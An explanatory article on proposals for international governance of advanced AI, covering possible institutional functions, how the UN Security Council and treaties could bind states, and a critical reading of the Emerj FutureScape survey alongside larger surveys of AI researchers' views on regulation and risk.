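# Should the United Nations or another international body govern advanced AI? What AI researchers say, and the arguments on each side

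## What would it mean for an international body to govern advanced AI?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means rule-setting, monitoring or coordination by states acting together. This includes both a scientific panel that publishes a yearly report and a worldwide ban on building certain systems. Proposals go back at least to 2013. They reached mainstream politics a decade later, when several governments, international organisations and leading AI companies supported a new institution of some kind (Maas and Villalobos, 2023, *International AI Institutions*). Some proposals put the United Nations (UN) in charge. Others call for a separate agency, or for a small club of countries where the relevant companies are based. Debates about whether any of this is wise are easily confused because people have different bodies in mind, ranging from a committee of academics to something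 close to a world government.

Advanced AI covers systems at or beyond the most capable level of their time, including hypothetical ones that would outperform humans at most tasks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser phrase, "highly capable and general purpose". Regulators want something they can measure, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines "frontier" models as those trained with the most computing power, or compute, to date. It reports an emerging threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for extra official scrutiny. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and governments use it because they often can't tell what a system can do until its developer has trained it. For the hypothetical systems, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives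 the usual names, which are artificial general intelligence for AI with human-level cognitive abilities and superintelligence for anything above that.

The harms at issue are misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power. Misuse is the most concrete. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and a weapon designed with AI in one country can be used in another. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, states that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. The same report lists concentration of power, in which a few companies or states gain wealth and influence that nobody else can check. Hedging against AI risk means taking precautions against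 serious harms like these while unsure whether they will occur.

### The jobs, from a report to a ban

Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international bodies and group them into four hypothetical institutions. Four of the functions involve research and spreading the technology, and the other four involve making and enforcing rules. Maas and Villalobos sort forty-nine proposals into seven models. The two schemes overlap heavily. Both include distributing access to AI, which helps protect against harm mainly because a country might accept rules in return for the technology. The other functions range roughly from weak to strong. Neither paper specifies what a state gives up at each step, but one can infer it from what existing international bodies do.

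| Job | Existing example | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Some experts' time, and the ease of denying an agreed finding |
| Host talks | Conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention | The option of staying silent |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Freedom to write its own rules and still expect other countries to accept its products |
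| Collect incident reports | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under a 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | The right to keep an accident quiet |
| Inspect | The IAEA's safeguards department, which checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons | Closed doors: foreign officials enter its sites and may see secrets |
| License | Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) | Freedom to let an activity go ahead without a permit |
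| Prohibit | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | The capability itself, even if a rival might be cheating |
| Build AI jointly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Money and sole control of the results; in the strongest version, the right to a programme of its own |

The model in the top row takes little power from governments, and they have kept it that way. The recent IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues describe drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states, yet state representatives approve the panel's key documents line by line. Any amendments they make must agree with the underlying scientific report. The panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It is doubtful that the model would transfer to AI, because there is too little research to assess. One critic in Maas and Villalobos's review points out that almost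 two decades of multilateral assessments came before the IPCC.

Talks are also easy to hold, but they may achieve little. When a forum includes every country, its agreements tend to be limited to what the least willing member will sign. A smaller forum, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, moves faster but leaves out countries, most obviously China, whose absence may make its agreements ineffective.

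International standards can be effective when countries penalise non-compliance. In aviation, for example, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. Trager and colleagues, in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos summarise, would apply this model to AI. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and members would put up trade barriers against any country that lacks a certificate or has uncertified AI in its supply chains. Each government would still police its own developers, so industrial secrets would mostly stay within each country.

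The UN's advisory body suggested a weaker form of incident reporting than the nuclear convention's, in which states would voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. A voluntary system lets a government withhold embarrassing incidents, which are presumably the ones its neighbours most want to know about.

"Inspection" also covers a wide range. In the least intrusive form that Ho and colleagues describe, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and similar bodies go further and check whether a country has adopted good rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them. A still more intrusive option is for an international body to detect and inspect large data centres, which would be partly comparable to what the IAEA does. Consensus gets harder to reach as monitoring gets more intrusive.

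Licensing has fewer precedents. Under CITES, national authorities issue the permits and an international secretariat keeps a database of the trade. Belfield's plan would divide the work on AI similarly. A company would first have to notify its own government of a planned frontier training run. Later it might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already write, and the regulator could in time refuse permission. An international agency would monitor and harmonise these national regimes. The campaign group PauseAI wants the international agency itself to approve training runs above a certain size. Governments would give up more control under PauseAI's proposal, because the agency could block a run they wanted to allow.

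A prohibition can be narrow. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed a red line, meaning an outright ban, on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. A ban also doesn't always include inspections. States have banned biological weapons by treaty, but their negotiations over verification, the means by which parties check on each other, failed. The order of jobs in the table is therefore only approximate, because a ban that nobody checks may burden a government less than a serious inspection of its data centres.

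Joint AI development is the hardest function to rank by how much it would bind countries, because the proposals differ so widely. Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" like CERN, in which leading researchers would get computing power and access to companies' models to make AI more reliable. A country could join and continue its other work. The UN's advisory body ranked seven functions by institutional "hardness" and put collaboration on data, compute and talent below reporting and peer review. At the other extreme, Andrea Miotti proposes combining joint research with prohibition. A consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from exceeding a set amount of compute. The idea goes back to the American plan of 1946 for an international authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

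No single organisation has to do all of this, and the UN need not do any particular part of it. CERN and the G7, for example, are both outside the UN system. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the institutions they describe should be new or develop from existing ones. Maas and Villalobos caution that people who draw analogies with decades-old agencies may underestimate how much states now prefer to expand the role of existing bodies and sign non-binding agreements.

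### How the United Nations can bind a state

The UN has no legislature. Each member state has one vote in its General Assembly, which can discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it under the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945. States have no legal duty to follow these recommendations, even those on peace and security, which need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly can spend the UN's budget and create subsidiary bodies on its own authority. These powers are enough for the first two jobs in the table, and the Assembly used them to set up the UN's existing AI panel and dialogue.

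The UN's binding power belongs to the Security Council, which has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that serve two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. A decision of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. A resolution may only be advice, however. The research service of the German Bundestag notes that the Council can issue mere recommendations under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and can bind states outside that chapter. Whether a resolution is binding therefore depends on its wording.

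The remaining route is a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Most of the bodies in the table work this way. ICAO, for instance, is a specialized agency under the UN Charter. Governments create such an agency by a separate agreement and then link it to the UN, so a country can belong to the agency but not the UN, or to the UN but not the agency. The UN can still start the treaty process. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have urged countries to use the General Assembly to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty setting up an International AI Safety Agency. The United Nations advisory body reported after its consultations that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with such powers.

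### One training run, and a country that objects

Suppose a company in country A is about to start a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Other governments fear the finished model would help amateurs make biological weapons, but country A's government refuses to stop the run despite their complaint. What would have to happen for the UN to forbid it?

Getting a debate would be relatively easy. Any UN member can bring the situation to the Security Council, and nine Council members can put it on the agenda over A's protests because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. The General Assembly could urge A to halt, unless the Council was already handling the matter, but A could ignore it.

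A would also reply that a computation inside its own borders is its own business, and the Charter gives that reply some support. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. So the Council would have to determine, under Article 39, that the training run is a threat to the peace. The Charter does not rule this out, because it does not define such a threat. But the members would be judging a model that does not exist yet, based on forecasts of its capabilities. While they debated, they could call on A to pause the run as a provisional measure.

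The Security Council would then vote. If country A is a permanent member, it can veto enforcement against itself, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are both permanent members. If A is not a permanent member, it needs one of the five to veto enforcement on its behalf.

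If the resolution passes and the company carries on anyway, the Council can require members to cut economic relations and communications with A. For a training run, that would presumably mean cutting off chips, spare parts and foreign cloud services. The Council can also take armed action under Article 42, but it relies on members to carry out the sanctions and supply the forces. All of this takes time. Belfield says training the most capable systems takes months, so sanctions that needed a year to have an effect would come after the model was finished.

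If A had already joined a treaty with a licensing clause, its government would have agreed in advance to accept a refusal, and the dispute would be over whether it keeps its word. If A had stayed out, the treaty could not forbid the run, though its members could put pressure on A to join. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, countries without an internationally certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. Such pressure works best on countries that cannot make these chips themselves.

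The question "Should the UN have a role in governing AI?" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the role. Researchers who answer yes may want anything from a climate-style panel, which would place almost no burden on any government, to the UN-backed agency that Turchin and colleagues proposed, which they said would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI" (quoted in Maas and Villalobos).

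## What did researchers answer when asked whether the UN should be involved?

For its FutureScape survey, the company Emerj interviewed 32 people it calls PhD AI researchers and asked them whether international bodies like the UN should play a role in guiding AI. Most said yes, though the question did not specify what that role would be. Emerj's *Should the United Nations Play a Role in Guiding Post-Human Artificial Intelligence?* calls the result "an overwhelming yes", but the answers don't support a claim that strong.

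Emerj is a market research company that covers only AI, according to the podcast Machine Ethics. Its six articles about the survey are undated, but the series began in early 2019. *The Singularity Called* (2019), a blog post from 18 February, mentions that the first article had just been published, and AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, a later collection of forecasts, also places the survey in 2019. The respondents therefore almost certainly gave their views more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

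Emerj built the survey around the "technological singularity", a hypothetical event in which computers surpass human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge proposed the idea in 1993, drawing partly on a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

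Emerj's definition doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports that only two respondents expected one, while eight expected AI to gradually take over more and more tasks. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports that 21% thought the singularity would probably never happen. So respondents who said yes to the UN might have been thinking of very different dangers, and some might not have been thinking of advanced AI at all.

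### Nineteen people out of thirty

Emerj reports that 63% of respondents saw some role for international organisations and 23% thought these organisations should not interfere. Three respondents said the organisations should get involved but not yet, and one found it too hard to tell.

These percentages fit 30 answers, not 32: 19 people saw a role (63%), seven wanted none (23%), three said not yet (10%) and one couldn't tell (3%). Out of 32, seven people would be 22% and eight would be 25%, so no whole number gives 23%. Presumably two interviewees skipped the question or gave answers that Emerj couldn't classify. The total varies elsewhere in the series too. The figures on timing fit 29 answers, and one count in the final article is out of 33, one more than the number of people Emerj says it interviewed. This looks like carelessness and doesn't change the broad result, but it's a reason not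 to rely on any single percentage.

There were also only thirty answers. If they came from a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who saw a role would run from about 45% to 78%, so researchers as a whole could be slightly against the idea or strongly for it.

Even that wide range understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if every AI researcher had the same chance of ending up in the survey and ignores who agrees to answer questions about the singularity. Emerj acknowledges that people who responded may be more likely than others to believe that the singularity will come, and come soon. It cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who said of an earlier questionnaire on machine intelligence that he "wouldn't think of responding" to it because it was so biased. People like Dreyfus are probably missing from Emerj's sample too. Their absence may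 not have inflated the 63% by much, since half of the respondents who expected no singularity still wanted international bodies involved, but that half was only about three people.

Emerj does not say how many people it invited, and it uses the word "consensus" in most of its article titles. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) was more open about a similar survey of 386 experts. It said it had invited more than 4,000 and called the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing".

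Emerj was not neutral on the subject, either. Its founder, Daniel Faggella, writes that he has urged humanity since 2013 to "come together globally" and decide how to reach a post-human future without violent conflict. His advocacy matters a little because respondents answered in their own words and Emerj sorted the answers into categories, and some could easily have gone into a different one. It is not evidence that the company skewed the results.

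### Why most saw a role

Several people based their answers on how much is at stake. Daniel Berleant changed the question to whether AI should be the subject of international agreements, and answered that anything so critical to humanity's future should be "on the table" for serious negotiation. Kevin LaGrandeur thought that strong AI needs international regulation "just as it is with nuclear weapons — and for the same reasons", though he didn't give those reasons in his published answer. Miguel Martinez worried that malicious use could be disastrous as systems become more intelligent. All three explained why somebody should act, but they said much less about why an international body would do it well. Berleant's agreements would not need the UN, since states can negotiate with one another directly.

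Noel Sharkey wanted a new UN treaty to ban weapons that "hunt, target and kill people" without a human in control who checks that each target is legitimate. In support, Emerj cites an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in which almost four thousand AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Sharkey clearly favoured UN involvement, but he also told Emerj that the singularity will never happen, so his answer does not support UN control of superintelligent machines.

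Eyal Amir was concerned that market forces would push people into using "cognitive prostheses", devices that extend the mind, because anyone without one would fall behind. He wanted to regulate both the devices and the information that companies could take from people's brains. James Hendler called the singularity "a distraction" from the question of how to control AI's effects on society. He expected some of those effects to be good, such as an end to illiteracy.

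Pieter Mosterman made the most detailed proposal, in answer to a separate question about what businesses and governments should do now. Emerj's *The Role of Business and Government Leaders in Guiding Post-Human Intelligence* records that he wanted an international board to monitor and approve the problems that people give AI to solve, as well as required certification and audits. His proposal resembles the licensing schemes for large training runs, but his board would license the uses of AI instead of its development, and there are far more uses than large training runs.

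Three of the people Emerj classified as answering yes had serious doubts. Michael Bukatin began his answer with "If they can" and added that international bodies seem "a bit too slow" for the pace of AI. James Hughes said yes but called the UN and the World Trade Organization "just the best we have right now" and hoped for more effective institutions with a direct connection to the world's citizens. Patrick Ehlen expected future AI to be decentralised, with no obvious legal entity to regulate, which he thought would make top-down control "challenging, if not downright impossible".

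It's odd to count Ehlen's answer as a yes. He predicted that governing AI would be difficult, but he didn't say in the published extract that international bodies should try. Bukatin's answer is a conditional yes at best. If Emerj had counted both men as undecided, the share in favour would have been 17 out of 30, or 57%. If it had added the three people who said "not yet", who accepted a role in principle, to its 19, the share would have been 22 out of 30, or 73%. Either count is defensible, so the headline figure depends quite heavily on how Emerj read a few short answers.

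### Why others said no, or not yet

Robin Hanson wrote that international bodies have "very limited abilities to coordinate", that governments should therefore save those abilities for clear and important tasks, and that nobody could yet identify such a task for AI. He made a similar point when Emerj asked him, for *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, whether AI systems would merge or stay separate. He answered that the world has always been fragmented because coordination is "just very hard", and that civilisation is learning to do it better only slowly.

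Pei Wang also thought international bodies should wait to get involved, in his case until society has "a better idea about how AI systems work". His objection could remain after Hanson's is resolved, because governments might agree on a clear task, such as keeping AI-designed weapons away from amateurs, long before anyone can explain what happens inside the systems.

By Emerj's percentages, about three of the seven people who wanted no involvement thought the institutions were ineffective, and about two thought they would serve their own political interests. Peter Boltuc called these bureaucracies "inefficient and often harmful" and preferred groups of competent people who work with general intelligence rather than against it. But when Emerj asked what leaders should do now, he said that no company or government should get a monopoly on advanced AI, though he didn't explain who would prevent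 one.

Riza Berkan objected that political institutions all exist "to protect a territory" and could only slow progress by bringing in fear, religion and nationalism. He also told Emerj that there is no evidence for the singularity and described intelligence as one of nature's "unstoppable forces". Someone who believes both has little reason to want any regulator, so his answer is only partly about the UN.

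Danko Nikolic said no because he doesn't see AI as a serious danger, not because of how well international bodies work. He said that nuclear weapons will always be "a million times more dangerous than AI". In his answer about businesses and governments, he called the problem of AI imaginary and said the international community should worry instead about issues including nuclear weapons, global warming, terrorism and the gap between rich and poor.

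Only Keith Wiley was unsure. He expected governments to magnify the effect of AI, for better or worse, and had "no idea" whether the result would be wonderful or comparable to nuclear weapons.

Among the respondents who gave a plain yes or no, a clear majority said yes, by 19 to seven. But calling this "an overwhelming yes" leaves out that more than a third of the 30 did not endorse involvement at the time, and that several of those who did were pessimistic about it. The majority also agreed only to a very weak statement, which Emerj words as a belief that "there exists some role" for international organisations. Both a yearly scientific report and a worldwide ban would fit that wording.

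### Did people who expected the singularity sooner want more governance?

Emerj compared people's answers about the UN with the dates they gave for the singularity. The numbers don't support its conclusion that those who expected the singularity sooner were more favourable to international involvement, though such a link would make sense, since a nearer danger is more urgent.

One person who expected the singularity between 2021 and 2035 wanted no international involvement, as did two who expected it between 2036 and 2060. The percentages in the article on timing imply that these groups had about six and seven members. If they all answered the question about the UN, three of the 13 were opposed, or 23%, the same share as in the whole survey. The group that expected the singularity between 2061 and 2100 had about five members and was, if anything, the most favourable of the three. None of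 them was opposed outright, though one said "not yet".

The opposite conclusion isn't firm either, because in a group of six, one person's answer counts for 17 percentage points. If one more person who expected the singularity before 2036 had said no, that group would have been the most opposed to UN involvement of the three. For the years 2101 to 2200, Emerj reports an equal split between yes, no and hard to tell, which suggests that one person gave each answer.

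In another comparison, Emerj found that two of the three people who expected the singularity to come from brain-like chips or software opposed international governance, and it attributed this to the small sample. It was less careful about the reasons for opposition. All three opponents who gave dates before 2060 thought international organisations would be ineffective, and Emerj suggested that if they were representative, a "somewhat large population" of researchers would share this view. Some researchers surely do, but three people are too few to estimate how many.

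The most suggestive pattern in Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* is that every respondent who thought humans would have no role after the singularity, or that it could go either way, supported some international response. People who see a real chance of catastrophe would naturally want more protection against it. But only one person was sure that humans would have no role. The rest of the group, about ten people, were the 33% who said it could go either way. Emerj also compared the answers about the UN with several other factors, and with groups this small, some comparisons will show a pattern by chance.

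### Who the respondents were, and what they said about regulation

Emerj usually calls its interviewees "PhD AI researchers", but it wrote in its second article that "almost all" of them are in the AI field. Even "almost all" seems a bit overstated. Hanson is best known as an economist, Hughes is a sociologist, LaGrandeur is a professor of English and Boltuc is a philosopher. All four have written about AI or its consequences, but none is an AI researcher in the narrow sense of someone who builds or studies the systems.

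Including these four respondents barely affects the result, because they disagreed with one another. Hughes and LaGrandeur saw a role for international bodies, Boltuc saw none and Hanson said not yet. Without them, 17 of 26 (65%) would be in favour. It also isn't obvious that they should be left out. They don't belong in a survey of what AI researchers think, but the question is partly about what international organisations can do. An economist or a sociologist may know more about that than someone who designs neural networks, and most of the other respondents have no special expertise on the UN.

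The last article in the series reports a result that is in tension with the majority for a UN role. Emerj asked what businesses and governments should do to steer AI in a better direction, and reports that 63% of respondents said regulation should be avoided and 34% said it was needed. These percentages are consistent with 20 and 11 of all 32 people. If 19 of the 32 wanted international bodies involved and 20 wanted to avoid regulation, at least seven held both views.

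These answers may be consistent, since someone could want the UN to host talks, share the benefits of AI or ban a few weapons while opposing general rules for the industry. But they are hard to reconcile with Emerj's claim that the largest group of respondents thought international organisations "need to regulate AI".

The finding that 63% rejected regulation may be no more reliable than the finding that 63% supported a role for the UN. Emerj says that only 3% of respondents failed to mention regulation overtly, yet many of the answers it prints don't mention it. Steve Omohundro, for example, called for wider understanding of the issues, and Igal Raichelgauz advised keeping up with progress in AI. Peter Voss is one of the few who plainly argued against restrictions, saying that only "powerful entities and outlaws" would then work on AI. Emerj may have counted answers that didn't mention regulation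 as opposing it.

Only 14% of respondents to the same open question proposed managing common interests such as AI risk internationally, which gives a rough idea of how many thought of international governance unprompted. Others may have felt they had already covered this, since Emerj had asked them about the UN separately, and one answer begins by referring back to the previous one.

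## What do larger surveys of AI researchers show?

Larger surveys have reached hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, but most covered the technology rather than who should govern it. Two included questions about international bodies. In 2019, people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rated how much they trusted the UN and other organisations with AI. In 2023, American computer science professors picked their preferred regulator from a list that included a global one. The news site Axios ran the 2023 poll with the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University, and published the results in *Exclusive survey*.

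The other surveys in the table bear on the question less directly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a University College London (UCL) survey of researchers' fears. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises forecasts that researchers gave in late 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, describes how AI Impacts collected those forecasts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research.

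| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2019 | 524 authors | 17% of 3,030 | How far they trusted each body to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 to 3 | UN 1.74; European Union 1.98; scientific bodies above 2.0 |
| Axios | July to August 2023 | 213 computer science professors at leading US universities | Not given | Who should regulate AI | Federal agency 37%; global organisation or treaty 22% |
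| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% of 99,516 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%; existential risk 3.4% |
| AI Impacts, with figures from Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 10% of 19,874 | How likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
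| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 14% of 182 | Whether "red lines" for AI that automates AI research are a good idea | Divided |

### Trust in the UN before ChatGPT

The conference authors gave the UN an average trust score of 1.74, just above the scale's midpoint of 1.5 but below their scores for the European Union and scientific organisations. The American public gave the UN only 1.06 on the same scale. Researchers seem to trust the UN a good deal more than ordinary Americans do, though part of the gap may come from nationality, since people from many countries publish at these conferences.

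Respondents were asked whether the UN would act in the public interest if it already had a role in AI, so the 1.74 average doesn't measure support for giving it that role. Someone could think that the UN means well but gets nothing done, rate it 2, and still want it kept out of AI. Robin Hanson made a similar complaint in the FutureScape survey, where he criticized international bodies' limited ability to coordinate, not their motives. Another person might rate the UN 1 and still support a treaty because they trust rival companies even less.

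The average also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. The same score could come from hundreds of researchers who all mildly trust the UN or from two camps with opposite views.

The ranking is probably more informative than the scores themselves. Researchers put the most trust in scientific bodies, whose usual job is to assess evidence. This supports a panel modelled on the IPCC more than an agency that licenses training runs, though it may only reflect scientists' trust in other scientists.

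### Choosing a single regulator

The Axios poll's question was closer to who should have authority over AI. A new federal agency came first with 37%, followed by a global organisation or treaty with 22%, Congress with 16%, the White House with 4% and the private sector with 3%. The remaining 18% roughly matches the one in six who said AI shouldn't or can't be regulated.

The 22% (about 47 professors) put an international regulator first, but others may also want one. Suppose 80 out of 100 professors want both a federal agency and a treaty but consider the agency more urgent, while the other 20 want only the treaty. All 100 support a treaty, but only 20% would choose it in a poll that allows one answer. The share of these professors who would accept some international regulator could therefore be anywhere from about 22% to about 80%.

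The list of options split the American government into three, which could have drawn support away from the federal agency, but the agency still came first. Together the three national options got 57%, so the professors clearly preferred national action to international action. The global option led Congress by only about 13 people, which could easily be chance.

All of the respondents worked in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, and the Senate was about to hold a series of forums on AI. American professors therefore had an obvious reason to look first to the federal government. Professors in Kenya or Portugal, whose governments have no such companies to regulate, might well answer differently.

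The professors in the poll also supported regulation much more than the FutureScape respondents, most of whom reportedly wanted to avoid it. In 2023, "regulation" was the professors' most common answer when asked what would move AI in a positive direction. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may explain some of the change, but Emerj's way of counting answers was doubtful and the two surveys had very different respondents.

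### What worries researchers most

Support for an international body should depend partly on what people fear. When O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers what worried them most about AI, they classed 3.4% of those who answered as worried about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 0.2% named international competition or conflict.

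UCL's Ananya Karanam used this result to answer the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey asked for only one worry. A person can fear extinction but fear fake news more, perhaps because fake news is already here. The team also put worries about "alignment and control", whether AI will do what people want and stay under their control, in a separate category with another 4.0%. Including that category, the share could be as high as 7.4%, though some answers may count in both.

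In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that future AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance, Portfolio reports. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. These figures also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

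O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this kind of question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They have a point, since someone who has never thought about extinction will still write down a number when asked for one, and 10% is a convenient round number. But their own question can understate concern, because almost everyone may worry about a danger that no one considers their main worry.

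The two results can both be true, because a researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, expect AI to be good for the world on balance, and worry most about misuse. In the UCL survey, only 9% of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits.

The surveys' implications for international governance depend on which answer one uses. National law can deal with a fair amount of misinformation, bias and job loss, so a person who worries mainly about those has little reason to want an international agency inspecting data centres. Malicious use is less clear, since a criminal in one country can attack people in another. A 10% chance of losing control of the future would justify considerable precautions, and such a catastrophe would not stop at a border. But concluding from that probability that an international body is needed takes a further argument, which respondents did not make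 by giving AI Impacts a number. AI Impacts describes its survey as covering when AI will reach human level, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be.

### Who should be responsible

Two thirds of the UCL respondents thought that the creators of an AI system should answer for what it does once people use it. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to blame its users. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, adds that members of the public answered differently from researchers when asked whose job it is to keep the use of AI safe.

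Almost any system of government could hold creators responsible. A national court could do it, or an international agency could require states to do it. But holding creators responsible counts against leaving the problem to users, and perhaps against Pieter Mosterman's idea of licensing the uses of AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about responsibility more directly. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from different countries assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That second group includes both national and international institutions, so the result supports some form of public authority but doesn't show whether the experts preferred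 it at the national or international level.

The experts in that study also thought that, if things carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks they rated each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

### Red lines, openness and speed

The interviews by Field and colleagues are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. They asked about AI that automates AI research, the process I. J. Good thought would produce an intelligence explosion, and whether red lines should limit it. They used "red line" loosely, for any limit that should prompt a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. So someone who accepted their red lines would not necessarily accept an outright ban or want an international body to impose one.

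The interviewees were divided, and even the supporters saw problems, including how to define the limit. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger quite well, but nobody knows how to measure it. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a system could reach that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. A forecasting researcher described a trade-off in which the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it.

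A former employee of a leading AI company also objected that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would not help when it was needed. Some interviewees thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable level of surveillance.

According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. In the main text, only five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Both statements could be right, since a person can want transparency and fixed thresholds at once, but the evidence for "almost all" is thin. The interviewees mostly wanted mandatory reporting of progress in automating AI research and a better view of the systems that companies use internally. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research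 models to themselves, in which case outsiders would know little about them unless companies had to report.

A government could require such reports without any treaty. If it shared them with other governments, the arrangement would resemble the existing reporting system for nuclear accidents. Researchers who reject an international ban could therefore still support an international body that collects information. This is one of the weaker roles such a body could have, and the conference authors' trust in scientific bodies also suggests support for a weaker role.

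Field and colleagues don't claim to describe AI researchers in general. They looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related topics, and found others through personal contacts. One author sorted the themes alone, and an AI system helped classify people's positions. Many of the participants had chosen to work on automated AI research, so it is unsurprising that 20 of the 25 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

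The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow down development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the current pace. In the UCL survey two years earlier, about four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

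With 103 respondents, the 40% could be off by almost ten points from chance alone. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* explains that the poll was open to people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Cybernews also ran the poll within weeks of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigning over fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade, so respondents may have been unusually pessimistic. Wanting slower development also doesn't imply wanting a treaty, because each government could slow down its own companies if it believed that the others would do the same.

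### Signatures are not samples

Open letters are better known than any of these surveys, but unlike the surveys, they don't count people who disagree. A letter lists only people who agree, so it can't show whether they make up 2% of the field or 90%.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did many people outside AI research. A ban is the strongest measure an international body could be asked to enforce, but the statement does not name a body to enforce it.

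"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, is more interesting as evidence because of who signed it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed the letter at its launch worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The academic surveys mostly miss these people. They were also asking for a way to slow down their own industry, and people who argue against their own interests are usually a bit more credible.

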